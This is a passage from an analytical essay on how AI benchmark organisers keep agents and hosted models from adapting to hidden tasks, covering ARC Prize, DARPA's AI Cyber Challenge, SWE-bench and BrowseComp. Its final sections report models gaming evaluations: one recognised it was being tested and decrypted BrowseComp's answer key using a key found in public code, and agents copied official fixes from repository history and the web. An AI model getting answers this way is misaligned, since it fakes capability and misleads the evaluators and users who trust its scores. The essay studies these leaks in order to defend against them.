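| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the servers of companies whose models it tests | Official scores for hosted models |
| Private | A small number of trusted parties | Final scores in the Kaggle contest |

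The middle, semi-private set exists because a hosted model can't solve a task without receiving it. In September 2026, for example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on the semi-private games. To get that score, the foundation had to send the games, move by move, to a computer OpenAI controlled.

If OpenAI had kept a record of the games, the 62.7% would still be a fair score, provided the model did not change during the test. But the next model's score would be too high if engineers used the record to prepare it for the games, or if the record ended up in its training data by accident.

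Micromouse organisers normally use a maze only once, so it does little harm that past mazes are public. ARC Prize tests one model after another on the same hidden tasks, so it has to keep them secret for as long as the benchmark is in use.

#### Data retention and Claude Fable 5

ARC Prize's main defence is to require a zero-data-retention agreement from every company whose model it tests. Under this agreement, the company keeps no copy of the requests or the model's answers. ARC Prize also keeps web search off in these tests, because a model that searched for part of a puzzle would send it to another company.

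The requirement can delay a test. In June 2026 ARC Prize held back its tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of a rule that data sent to the model would be kept for 30 days. Companies often keep requests for a while to investigate misuse, and a month is not long for that purpose. For a secret test, however, a month is as bad as a year, because someone could copy the tasks in a few seconds and deleting the data later would not undo that.

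If ARC Prize had made an exception and trusted Anthropic not to look at the tasks, it would have had a hard time refusing the same exception to anyone else, and each one would have made the semi-private set a little less private. By December, ARC Prize had a score for the successor model, Claude Fable 5.2. Its policy requires zero retention from every provider, so the two sides presumably reached some arrangement.

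Sculley and colleagues point out that even with an agreement, the organiser must trust the company not to change its policy and everyone who handles the test data to follow the rules without a slip. They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone sends it "over the wire". Most of them work for Kaggle, whose business is running tests on models that entrants send in, so they have an interest in this conclusion. I think their rule is too strict for a single test of a fixed model, because a leak would come too late to improve the model's score. It is a sensible precaution for tasks that the organiser wants to reuse.

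ARC Prize accepts part of this argument. Its policy acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, and ARC Prize releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also compares each model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so a model should have a larger unfair advantage there. If the gap between the two scores shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too.

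A shrinking gap between scores on the public and hidden test sets is weak evidence of a leak, because the gap also shrinks as models approach 100% on both. The sets differ in difficulty too, and on ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder. When ARC Prize verifies an outside team's agent, it allows the two scores to differ by up to 3 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. A modest leak could easily go undetected within the 15-point allowance.

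#### Agents that are half handed in

Many agents combine an outside builder's harness with a hosted model, and ARC Prize has a procedure for these. The builder submits a program as a Kaggle notebook. Staff read it to check that it doesn't record the tasks or contact unknown services. They then swap the public tasks for semi-private ones and start the program, which has to finish within 12 hours without manual help.

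This locks the harness as firmly as in the Kaggle contest, but the model stays under its maker's control. ARC Prize therefore restricts which makers it accepts. It rarely verifies agents that send tasks to an untrusted provider, and for its main leaderboard it requires commercial providers to earn more than $10 million a month. The reasoning is that a company with that many customers needs a model that is good at many things and has less reason to tune it for one puzzle test. That seems plausible, but a high score on a famous benchmark is also good advertising, which gives large companies a reason to tune for it. The rule also keeps small commercial providers off the main leaderboard even if they haven't tuned their models for the test.

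### Checking that a hosted model is unchanged

If a company promises to keep its model the same during a test, the organiser can check this only from the text that goes in and comes out. Without changing the model's name, the company could install new weights, add instructions or send difficult requests to a stronger model, and the organiser would still receive answers in the same format.

Asking the same questions twice doesn't settle the matter, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. With *n* tasks and a success rate of *p*, the difference between two scores from an unchanged model has a standard error of up to

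√(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 100 tasks and a 70% success rate, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 6.5 percentage points, so a drop from 70% to 64% could well be chance. To detect a 2-point change at two standard errors, the organiser might need as many as 4,200 tasks. Tests on that scale are expensive. ARC Prize's September test of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000 and covered far fewer games.

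A dishonest change would be even harder to detect, because a company that had seen the tasks could add help for those tasks alone without changing how the model behaves on anything else.

#### Dated snapshots

Many companies offer dated snapshots, which are versions of a model with a date in the name, and promise that each name will always refer to the same version. This prevents accidental mix-ups. If an organiser tests a snapshot from May on tasks written in June, and the company releases an update in July, everyone can tell which version earned the score. The promise is also specific enough for a whistleblower or a court to say if the company broke it. But the organiser still can't check whether the model under that name has changed.

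#### Published hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. If anyone changes a single weight in a model file, the fingerprint changes completely, and there is no publicly known way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A company can safely publish the fingerprint because it reveals essentially nothing useful about the weights.

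A builder can lock an agent by putting its weights, harness and settings into one file and publishing the file's hash before the tasks are revealed. Later, an auditor computes the hash of the file that ran in the test. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed in between. This works very well for open-weight agents, since anyone can download the file and check it.

With a hosted model, the fingerprint proves that the company had a certain file before the reveal, but not that this file answered the questions. The company could register one version and run another, as a Micromouse builder could leave one mouse with the officials and race an identical one. To rule this out, an auditor would need to watch the run or have another way to link the answers to the file.

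An organiser can also publish a hash of its private tasks before entries close, so that it can later prove it did not swap any to favour a particular contestant. The K Prize could not have done this because it had no tasks yet, but its organisers could have published a hash of the program that would collect them.

#### Secure hardware

Some processors can provide the missing link between the file and the answers. They run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the owner of the machine can't read. A test with such hardware would go roughly like this:

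1. The company publishes the hash of its model and the software that runs it, before the reveal.
2. It loads them into the sealed area. The chip computes the hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The organiser sends a random number, which the chip includes in the signed message. This stops the company from reusing an old message.
4. The organiser checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one.
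5. If they match, the organiser sends the tasks in encrypted form, and only the program in the sealed area can decrypt them.

The company never hands over its weights or sees the tasks. If everything works, the organiser no longer has to take the company's word that the model is unchanged or that nobody has kept a copy of the tasks.

Someone still has to inspect the sealed program to make sure it doesn't save the tasks or send them elsewhere. The organiser has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from sealed memory. A large model also runs on many processors, so the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them. ARC Prize relies on contracts instead, backed by the threat of removing a company's scores and excluding it from future tests. This is cheaper, but the penalties deter only companies that think they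 might get caught.

### What the lock costs

A code lock, if it holds, prevents builders from adapting an agent to the tasks after seeing them. Organisers can be nearly certain that it holds for agents that builders hand in, but they have to trust the makers of models that are not handed in. Requiring builders to hand in their agents is safer, but it excludes some of the strongest contestants. For this reason, the K Prize in early 2025 was a poor guide to what AI could do with real software bugs, even though the test was very well protected.

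Builders also lose the chance to fix silly mistakes. A mouse in London could fail because it caught on a piece of tape, and an agent can fail because a folder has a different name on the organiser's computer. ARC Prize publishes tasks in the same format as the hidden ones, so a builder can catch some of these mistakes by running the whole program on the published tasks first. If a program needs manual attention, staff may return it for revision, which does no harm as long as they tell the builder about the fault and reveal nothing about the tasks.

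Choosing between new tasks and secret ones also involves a trade-off. Because the K Prize used bugs from one spring, an agent in a later round would face different bugs, and a higher score could mean either a better agent or easier bugs. ARC Prize can compare 24.03% with 91.25% with much more confidence, but it has to guard its tasks all year. In either case, outsiders can't repeat the official test while the tasks are secret.

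Finally, a deadline excludes any agent that arrives late, and a later agent may do much better. ARC Prize's 2025 winner solved about a quarter of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and a year later four teams solved more than 85%. Sculley and colleagues argue that excluding late entries matters little, because whenever they have combined the submissions to a Kaggle contest, the result has barely beaten the winner. They infer that the contestants had already got nearly everything out of the data that the contest's limits allowed, but combining old entries can't show how well a new model would do.

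## Which parts of an agent the lock must cover

When a Micromouse judge collects a mouse, the judge has everything that determines how it will drive. An agent has more parts, and often its builder holds some of them while a model company holds the rest. One hash can cover all the parts, but only if the builder includes them all in the hashed file. If the file contains the weights but not the prompt, the builder can rewrite the prompt after seeing the tasks and the hash will still match.

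### What a builder could change

The weights are the most obvious thing to lock because they have room for every answer. If the repairs for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified average 33 lines, as in the full benchmark, they come to about 16,500 lines of code, probably less than a megabyte of text. A large model's weights take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes. A builder who trained the model on those repairs after the reveal could hide them all there, and nobody would find them by inspecting the weights.

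A prompt has much less room, but one added sentence could give away most of an ARC-AGI-3 game, because the agent has to work out each game's goal for itself. The sentence might hint, for example, that a block has to match the pattern in the corner. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that each game's public name is a four-character code. The foundation keeps the games' longer, informal names private because even a name could hint at the goal.

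A tool's code can contain knowledge of the tasks. A builder who learned that several hidden games were mazes could add a flood-fill program, and the model would only have to call it. In an extreme case, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players, with no contribution from the model. Other tools are useful for almost any problem. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs' agent The Duck, which won the mid-season award, plays by writing and running Python code. But a builder might add even a general tool after seeing tasks where it helps, so the lock has to cover the list of tools as well as their code.

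Memory handling determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the harness has to delete or shorten earlier text. A builder who knew that the hidden games were long could allow more text, which would reveal only their length. Instructions for summarising the text could reveal far more. An agent told to note which doors are open, for example, would learn that the games have doors.

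Memory also has to change during a test, so the lock should fix only its initial contents and the program that manages it. Frieder's agents, for example, save reusable scripts along with their notes on each game, so by the end their folders contain code that nobody submitted.

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-6 Astra has at least six levels, from none to max. Like a switch on a mouse, a choice among six levels can carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. That hardly matters if the builder chooses once for the whole test. If the builder could choose separately for each of the 55 semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3, they could fit each choice to its game, and the choices could carry up to 142 bits in total.

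Limits on tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) can leak information in the same way. A builder who found out which tasks the agent had nearly finished could raise the limit for those tasks alone. Organisers also set limits, and should fix them in advance. The official ARC-AGI-3 test, for example, stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline.

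### The harnesses built around three games

ARC Prize had reason to worry about harnesses before it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It had hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tried the harnesses on all 25 public games, most of which the researchers had not seen.

The effect of the harness varied widely between games. On a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without it.

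*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that the model could read the grids and send its moves in the required format, because it could not have scored 97.1% otherwise. That seems right. The paper also concludes that specially built harnesses are a poor measure of general progress, since success on games the builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

The example is weaker support for that conclusion, because TR87 is not one of the three games the researchers had. If the builders of the Duke harness worked only from those three, then the harness carried over to one new game, where it scored 97.1%, and failed on another.

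The weights were the same in both TR87 tests, so apart from luck, the harness accounts for the entire 97-point difference. ARC Prize wanted its official leaderboard to inform the public about models, but a score like that would depend heavily on who built the harness. The foundation objected to harnesses fitted to particular games and to those with strategies for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. It even counted a hand-picked set of tools as a way to raise scores artificially.

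The first official leaderboard therefore used one short prompt for every model and provided no tools. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, asks for its next action, and says that its entire reply will be available on the next turn. ARC Prize compared this to a human tester arriving at its testing centre with no briefing and no outside tools. Builders could report scores from their own harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, which ARC Prize does not verify by default.

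With the minimal prompt, Opus 4.6 had the highest score at launch, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.10%.

### OpenAI turns on two settings

Later models also did badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning records to see how the two models went wrong. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. In July 2026 OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

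Sol's score puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Following ARC Prize's example, OpenAI's staff looked at what Sol was doing in the games. They published their explanation on 29 July 2026 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*.

They blamed much of the trouble on the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning (the text a model writes for itself before it replies) after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

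The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame of the game is a grid of 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 frames. The sixth level of vc33 takes about 50 actions, so the harness could delete the start of the level before the agent finished it.

OpenAI reran the games with two settings from its API. One retains the agent's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long, so the agent doesn't lose the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

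Sol's 38.3% came from public games with OpenAI's settings, so it does not replace the official 7.8%, which came from the semi-private games. Opus 5's 30.2% also came from semi-private games, with the official harness. This difference in games and setup undermines the comparison in The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

It is also unclear whether the public games are easier. *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. With the official harness, Sol did better on the public games, which fits the paper's description.

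François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he said that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were not allowed. He considered general settings fair if the company had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He admitted that different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

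### One model, two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two ways. The Standard harness uses the same minimal interface for every company and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also uses the company's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

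| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

Raising the effort from medium to max added 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with effort set to none. In the Standard runs, the model probably spent much of its reasoning rediscovering what it had worked out a few moves earlier. In the cases Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

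The table also shows why the lock should cover effort and spending limits. According to TNW, a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, the adapter result at max effort. The published version, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%, the result at high effort. The difference is small and could well be due to chance, but a company that quotes the best result after seeing all of them has chosen its setting too late. All eight runs also cost more than the $10,000 per run that ARC Prize's policy allows, so the foundation evidently did not apply its own limit.

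Many people, including TNW in its earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Readers of ARC Prize's *Results* could easily make the same mistake, because it gives only one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model, 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6. Elsewhere, ARC Prize now reports the two harnesses separately and labels each score.

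By December the foundation had results for newer models from three companies. The *Results* page lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which must be the adapter score if the model's Standard score is 81.2%.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness changes which model comes first and how far apart the models are. The three scores span 31 points with the Standard harness and less than 3 with the adapter. The larger gaps might reflect how well each model keeps notes rather than how well it works out unfamiliar games, so they don't make the Standard harness the better measure.

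### A late switch or a fair repair?

OpenAI examined its settings because Sol had done badly, which is similar to a Micromouse handler flipping a switch after watching a mouse fail. Such checks are also biased, because a company that gets a disappointing score will check whether the harness is holding its model back but has little reason to investigate a score that is too good.

But each of the two settings was either on or off for the whole test, so together they could carry at most 2 bits of information about the games, and they could not describe any particular game. OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so it had not invented them for ARC-AGI-3.

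The September test is better evidence. If the zero-data-retention agreement held, OpenAI had no copy of the semi-private games to study. Astra still scored 45 points more with the adapter than without it at the same high effort, and Google's and Anthropic's models improved too. A trick that depended on knowing the public games would not have produced those gains.

The case for the minimal harness is that it limits how much human ingenuity can affect the score. A model can still record its discoveries in its replies. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that this can work well, and a model that fails to take useful notes has a real weakness.

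However, giving every model the same interface doesn't treat them all equally. OpenAI trains its models to rely on private reasoning that stays in the conversation, so the official harness tested Sol under conditions it wasn't trained for. Similarly, if APEC erased every mouse's map after 42 cells, the contest would measure how well a mouse performs without a map, and a builder whose mouse depended on one could reasonably object.

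A benchmark organiser could separate a useful general setting from a late hint by controlling when the builder chooses it:

1. The builder tries different settings on the public tasks.
2. The builder writes the chosen settings, prompts, tools, effort and limits into one file, and publishes its hash.
3. The organiser runs that file once on the private tasks, with the same settings for every task.
4. The organiser runs the same model with the minimal harness for comparison.

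If an improvement appears on the public tasks but not on the private ones, the builder has probably fitted the settings to the public tasks. Settings that improve results on both sets help with tasks the builder has not seen.

ARC Prize already does much of this. A configuration file specifies the model, its reasoning level and its token limits, and must declare any added tools. The foundation uses a single run and tells companies not to expect repeated tests as a way to improve their models. But its policy doesn't explicitly require a company to finalize its adapter settings before seeing a private score.

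Even an improvement on private tasks could come from advice about ARC-AGI-3 games in general. An organiser could check for this by trying the same settings on unrelated work, such as software repairs. Retained reasoning should still help there, but advice about coloured grids should not.

With a hosted model, the lock can't cover the whole agent. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. If the company compacts conversations on its own servers, it could add a hint to the summarising instructions without changing the organiser's configuration file. The minimal harness doesn't remove this problem because, as *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges, a model may be using its own tools behind the interface.

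Micromouse builders choose their own chassis, motors, sensors and way of storing the map, and the contest ranks the complete machines. Under the same rules, OpenAI may use its own memory system if it fixes the design before the reveal, and 99.9% is a legitimate score for Astra with its adapter. The Standard harness is useful for a narrower comparison, in which every model gets the same equipment. A code lock can prevent late changes to the equipment, but the organiser still has to decide whether to rank models or complete agents.

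## Help during a run, from people and from the network

A code lock stops builders from changing an agent after the reveal, but people can still help the agent while it works. Someone might restart it after a crash, approve a command or tell it which file to look in. An agent can also find the answers in its files or on the internet. Micromouse rules don't deal with looking up answers, because a maze doesn't contain a copy of its own map.

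### What each kind of help tells the agent

Micromouse rules mostly cover how handlers physically intervene, but for agents it makes more sense to ask how much the help reveals about the task.

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug when its computer runs out of memory and the agent crashes. Restarting it from its last saved state gives it no information about the bug, so this is like picking up a mouse that has broken down, which British judges allow. But if someone restarts the agent because they saw it editing the wrong file, they are giving it the kind of help that APEC forbids for mice. The simplest way to prevent this is to let a program decide when to restart agents. The program could restart any agent that has produced nothing for ten minutes, whether or not the agent was on the right track.

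Approving an action reveals a little. Many agents ask a person for permission before they run a risky command. The answer is yes or no, so it carries at most 1 bit, and less if the person nearly always says yes. Someone who refuses one request in twenty passes on at most

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

per answer on average, or about 14 bits over 50 requests. Much of that may concern safety and have nothing to do with the solution, but a single refusal can save a task if it stops the agent from deleting a correct repair. APEC's old bonus for untouched mice would suit this case. The run still counts, but the agent loses the credit for working alone.

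A hint can give away most of the repair, as "give the variable a value first" does in the SymPy task. Micromouse rules forbid handlers from giving their mice information about the maze, and a test of unaided agents needs the same ban. If someone gives a hint by mistake, the organiser can undo it by erasing the agent's memory and restarting the task.

Erasing an agent's memory doesn't undo the builder's edits to the harness, and a new prompt or tool may contain what the builder learned by watching the agent. APEC lets a handler change a mouse's chip after erasing the map, but for agent benchmarks the British ban on loading new programs is safer.

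| Help | What it can reveal | Closest Micromouse rule | Possible benchmark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after a crash | Nothing, if a program decides | Allowed repair | Allow it, log it and keep the clock running |
| Approval of an action | Up to 1 bit per answer | Loss of a bonus | Log it and count the run as assisted |
| Hint | Anything | Prohibition | Ban it, or erase the memory and start again |
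| Edit to the harness | Anything, and it lasts | Prohibition, or erasure at APEC | End the run and treat the result as a new entry |

If a benchmark's organiser deducts points for help, the size of the deduction can decide the ranking. Suppose one agent solves 75 of 100 tasks alone, while another solves 70 alone and 12 more with some help. If an assisted success counts for half a point, the second agent leads by 76 to 75. If it counts for 0.4, the second agent loses by 74.8 to 75. It is better to publish the solo and assisted totals separately, along with a log of who helped, when, and in what words, so that readers can decide how much an assisted success should count.

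### A harness that changed during the game

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on a family of models, describes a long run in which a person kept changing the harness. Joel Zhang, a developer not affiliated with Google, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game Pokémon Blue on a live stream. The player explores towns and caves, trains creatures and must beat a series of opponents. The harness read the state from the game's memory and gave it to the model as text. It also kept a map of every square the agent had explored, much as a mouse maps the walls.

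The first run, which began on 28 March 2025, was partly meant to develop the harness in public, and the developer modified the setup "as difficulties arose". One difficulty was Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game where the player must push boulders onto switches. Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles but was making slow progress on the other two. The developer then added a tool, a second instance of Gemini with a prompt that explained how boulders move and what a solution should look like. The agent finished the game on 2 May after 813 hours.

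The tool contained no solutions, and Gemini had written most of the tool prompts itself. But the developer decided when to add the tool and which problem it was for. By adding it, he told the agent that boulder puzzles should be handled separately, which it had not worked out alone. Under British Micromouse rules, a handler could not have loaded an equivalent program.

A second run began on 22 May with a fixed harness and took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first. *Gemini 2.5* calls this run "fully autonomous", which is fair for the play itself. But the developer had finished the harness after watching an agent play the same game to the end, so the agent in the second run had a boulder tool before it met its first boulder. The second run therefore resembles APEC's chip change, in which the mouse starts with an empty map but runs a new program from a builder who has already seen the maze.

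We also can't tell from the halved time how much the harness changes helped, because the second run used a newer version of the model and a different prompt. Gemini had earlier wasted many hours looking for an item called TEA, which exists only in remakes of the game, so the new prompt told it to play as a newcomer and disregard its prior knowledge. The second run also included an optional dungeon that is probably the hardest in the game. With only one run of each kind, chance may explain some of the difference too. A cleaner test would use the finished harness, unchanged, on a game it wasn't built for.

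The harness itself once trapped the agent. A sloping road kept pushing the player south, and the harness could not press the buttons quickly enough to get the player off one square. After four hours of failed attempts, Gemini thought of using one of its Pokémon to fly to another town. Freeing the agent after an hour would have meant the developer was repairing his own equipment, which seems legitimate, but nobody would have learned that the agent could escape without him. An organiser could set a waiting time in advance and allow a rescue only after it has passed.

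### Six days without access

The AI Cyber Challenge took the opposite approach. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran this two-year contest for systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software. Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final in the summer of 2025. *SoK*, a study of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports that the systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 software projects, 48 of which counted towards the score. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

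Trail of Bits (2025), a security company whose system came second, summed up the rule on help as "Human interaction was strictly prohibited." DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) left the procedures for the final to a separate guide with the same authority, DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). Under that guide, the organisers didn't have to trust teams to leave their systems alone, because they revoked every team's access to the cloud account running its system when the round opened and restored it within a week of the close.

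The organisers also restricted the network, since a system with an open connection could have asked its builders for help. Systems could reach only the competition's own servers, approved language models and whatever they needed to build and run the software under test. The guide's "No Phoning Home" section warned teams against getting around these limits.

If something unexpected happened during the round, DARPA could decide what to do or put the question to the teams, who had 24 hours to consider a list of options before their leaders voted. This is a fair way to settle a dispute, but 24 hours was about a sixth of the contest, so a vote was too slow when something needed a quick repair.

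#### What the ban did to the scores

The ban made reliability extremely important. Team Atlanta, a group from several universities and Samsung Research, won with 392.8 points. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori followed with 219.4 and 210.7. Zhang and colleagues found that both runners-up were competitive early on, but that their systems showed no activity after the third and fourth of the seven phases. Another team's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed.

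The Java scores give some idea of how much these failures mattered, because the organisers released all but one of the scored Java flaws in the first two phases, while most of the systems were still working.

| | All points | Points on Java projects |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 122.1 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 63.8 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 106.3 |

Team Atlanta beat Theori by 86% overall but by only 15% on Java, where Team Atlanta's system was unavailable for every challenge from one of the projects. Theori may simply have been better at Java than at C, the other language in the contest, but a good part of Team Atlanta's overall margin probably came from its system staying available.

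The failures also affect the cost figures. Trail of Bits was proud of spending only $181 per point, compared with $263 for Team Atlanta, the winner. It spent $18,500 on computing, while Team Atlanta spent $73,900. Trail of Bits published those figures before DARPA released the contest's full data, which showed that the Trail of Bits system had stopped early. Some of the saving probably came from the early stop.

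Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. They tested three such techniques separately under laboratory conditions, and each found or repaired about half of the 63 planted flaws.

Builders knew that a small mistake could ruin their entry. Team Atlanta found one during a last test, a few hours before the deadline. Its system skipped files with "fuzz" in their path, because these normally contained testing code that it should not repair. But the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of some projects, so the system would not have repaired anything in them. The team fixed the mistake, although it later found that none of the projects in the final had such a name. It had also built several independent systems into its entry so that one failure would not stop the rest.

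DARPA wanted software that could run unattended, so it reasonably counted a crash as a failure. It also gave teams three unscored practice rounds to find and fix such problems. But in a benchmark meant to measure how well agents find security flaws, the ban mixes that ability with the ability to run without crashing. Letting the organisers restart the submitted program, unchanged, would partly separate the two. Every team would have the same right to a restart.

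In the contest, a correct repair was worth 6 points at the start of a challenge, and its value fell towards 3 by the deadline. A team whose system was down for hours would therefore have lost points for the delay without any special penalty. A restart would not have fixed every fault, since a program that filled its disk may well fill it again.

The teams' systems in the contest had to send records of their activity to the organisers, but Zhang and colleagues found these incomplete, partly because teams uploaded only some of their logs to save time. A benchmark that permits human help should therefore send every message from a person through a channel that the organiser records.

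### Agents that are meant to have help

A fair objection to banning help is that the test then measures autonomy, while many agents are built to work with people and can be useful without much autonomy. A programmer who uses a coding agent can answer its questions, read its first attempt and ask for changes. An agent that asks a good question about a vague bug report may be more useful than one that guesses, but in an unaided test nobody answers the question.

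Some evidence suggests that the missing conversation matters. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid software maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review agents' repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected many of the repairs that had passed the tests. In ordinary work a rejection usually comes with comments and the programmer tries again, but SWE-bench doesn't give the agent that chance.

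Zhang and colleagues saw something similar with software flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. The coding agent Claude Code, using a model from early 2025, produced 53 repairs that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found faults in 20 of them. Some of the faulty repairs only hid the crash, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover. A few words from a reviewer might have been enough to correct some of these.

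The organiser can answer the objection by reporting two scores, one for the agent alone and one for the agent with a helper. The second score needs extra rules, since a good helper could solve most of a task itself. The helper should not know the official solution and should get the same amount of time with every agent. The organiser should also measure how much the helper contributes. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the tasks alone and 80% with a reviewer. If a much weaker agent reaches 78% with the same reviewer, the 80% is mainly evidence of a good reviewer.

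Assisted tests take a lot of reviewers' time. Ten minutes of help on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take about 83 hours per agent. A reviewer who has seen one agent attempt a task also knows more when the next agent attempts it, so the organiser would need to rotate several reviewers. A smaller set of tasks would make this practical, but the scores would be less precise.

### When the agent finds the answer itself

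All of these rules apply to people. They assume that a contestant has to work out the answer if nobody tells it. This is true of a mouse, which can only sense the walls around it. An agent can open files and search the web, and sometimes it finds the answer there.

#### Repairs left in the files

SWE-bench had this problem in 2025. The code for each task comes with its history, a record of earlier and later versions in which each recorded change is called a commit. The SWE-bench team tried to remove every commit made after the task's starting point but missed some, so an agent that searched the history could find the official repair and copy it.

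The team called this an ordinary bug and fixed it. The bug had gone unnoticed partly because it seemed to affect only newer models. A leak has no effect until an agent looks for it, so an environment that seemed secure last year may not be secure with newer models.

To prevent this, Superconductor, a company that runs coding agents, prepares the history before each run by deleting everything after the task's starting point and keeping what came before. Deleting the whole history would also be an easy solution, but it would remove the old commits that real programmers use to understand why code looks as it does.

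Even then, other files can contain clues. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes a task based on a bug reported in 2019 in a program called jq. The test machine also had a copy of jq installed that dated from after the fix. When the agent tried to reproduce the bug with that copy, it got a clue that someone had already solved the problem.

#### Repairs on the web

The web is a much larger source of answers. In an audit of coding benchmarks, Cursor reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found the accepted fix or the corrected file online in 57% of the runs and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the history that came with the task. Cursor's product competes with Anthropic's, but the result is unsurprising because the fixes are public.

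BrowseComp is a more difficult case because its tasks require the web. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find by searching. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, published by Anthropic in 2026, reports 11 cases in which the model's answer came from material about the benchmark itself. Most were ordinary leaks, where a research paper or blog post had printed the question and its answer.

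In two other runs, the model searched for a long time without success and began to suspect that the question belonged to a test. According to The Decoder, it went through a list of known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp. The benchmark's makers had encrypted the answers, but the key was in their public code, and the model used it to decrypt them. A ban on human intervention would not have covered this, because no person had helped the model.

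Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. Opus 4.6 still got eight of them right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged answers, but only five remained correct. So the leaks had little effect on either model's total, but they helped the weaker model more on those questions. Anthropic could correct only for leaks it noticed. In separate tests with a single agent, an improved check found three cases for Opus and nine for Sonnet that the first check had missed.

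Another problem is that agents can leave traces on the live web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* explains that some shopping sites automatically turn search queries into permanent pages, even when no product matches. An agent's query about a BrowseComp question can therefore become a page that a later agent finds. The Micromouse equivalent would be a mouse leaving tyre marks on the maze floor that the next mouse could follow.

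#### Rules for the agent

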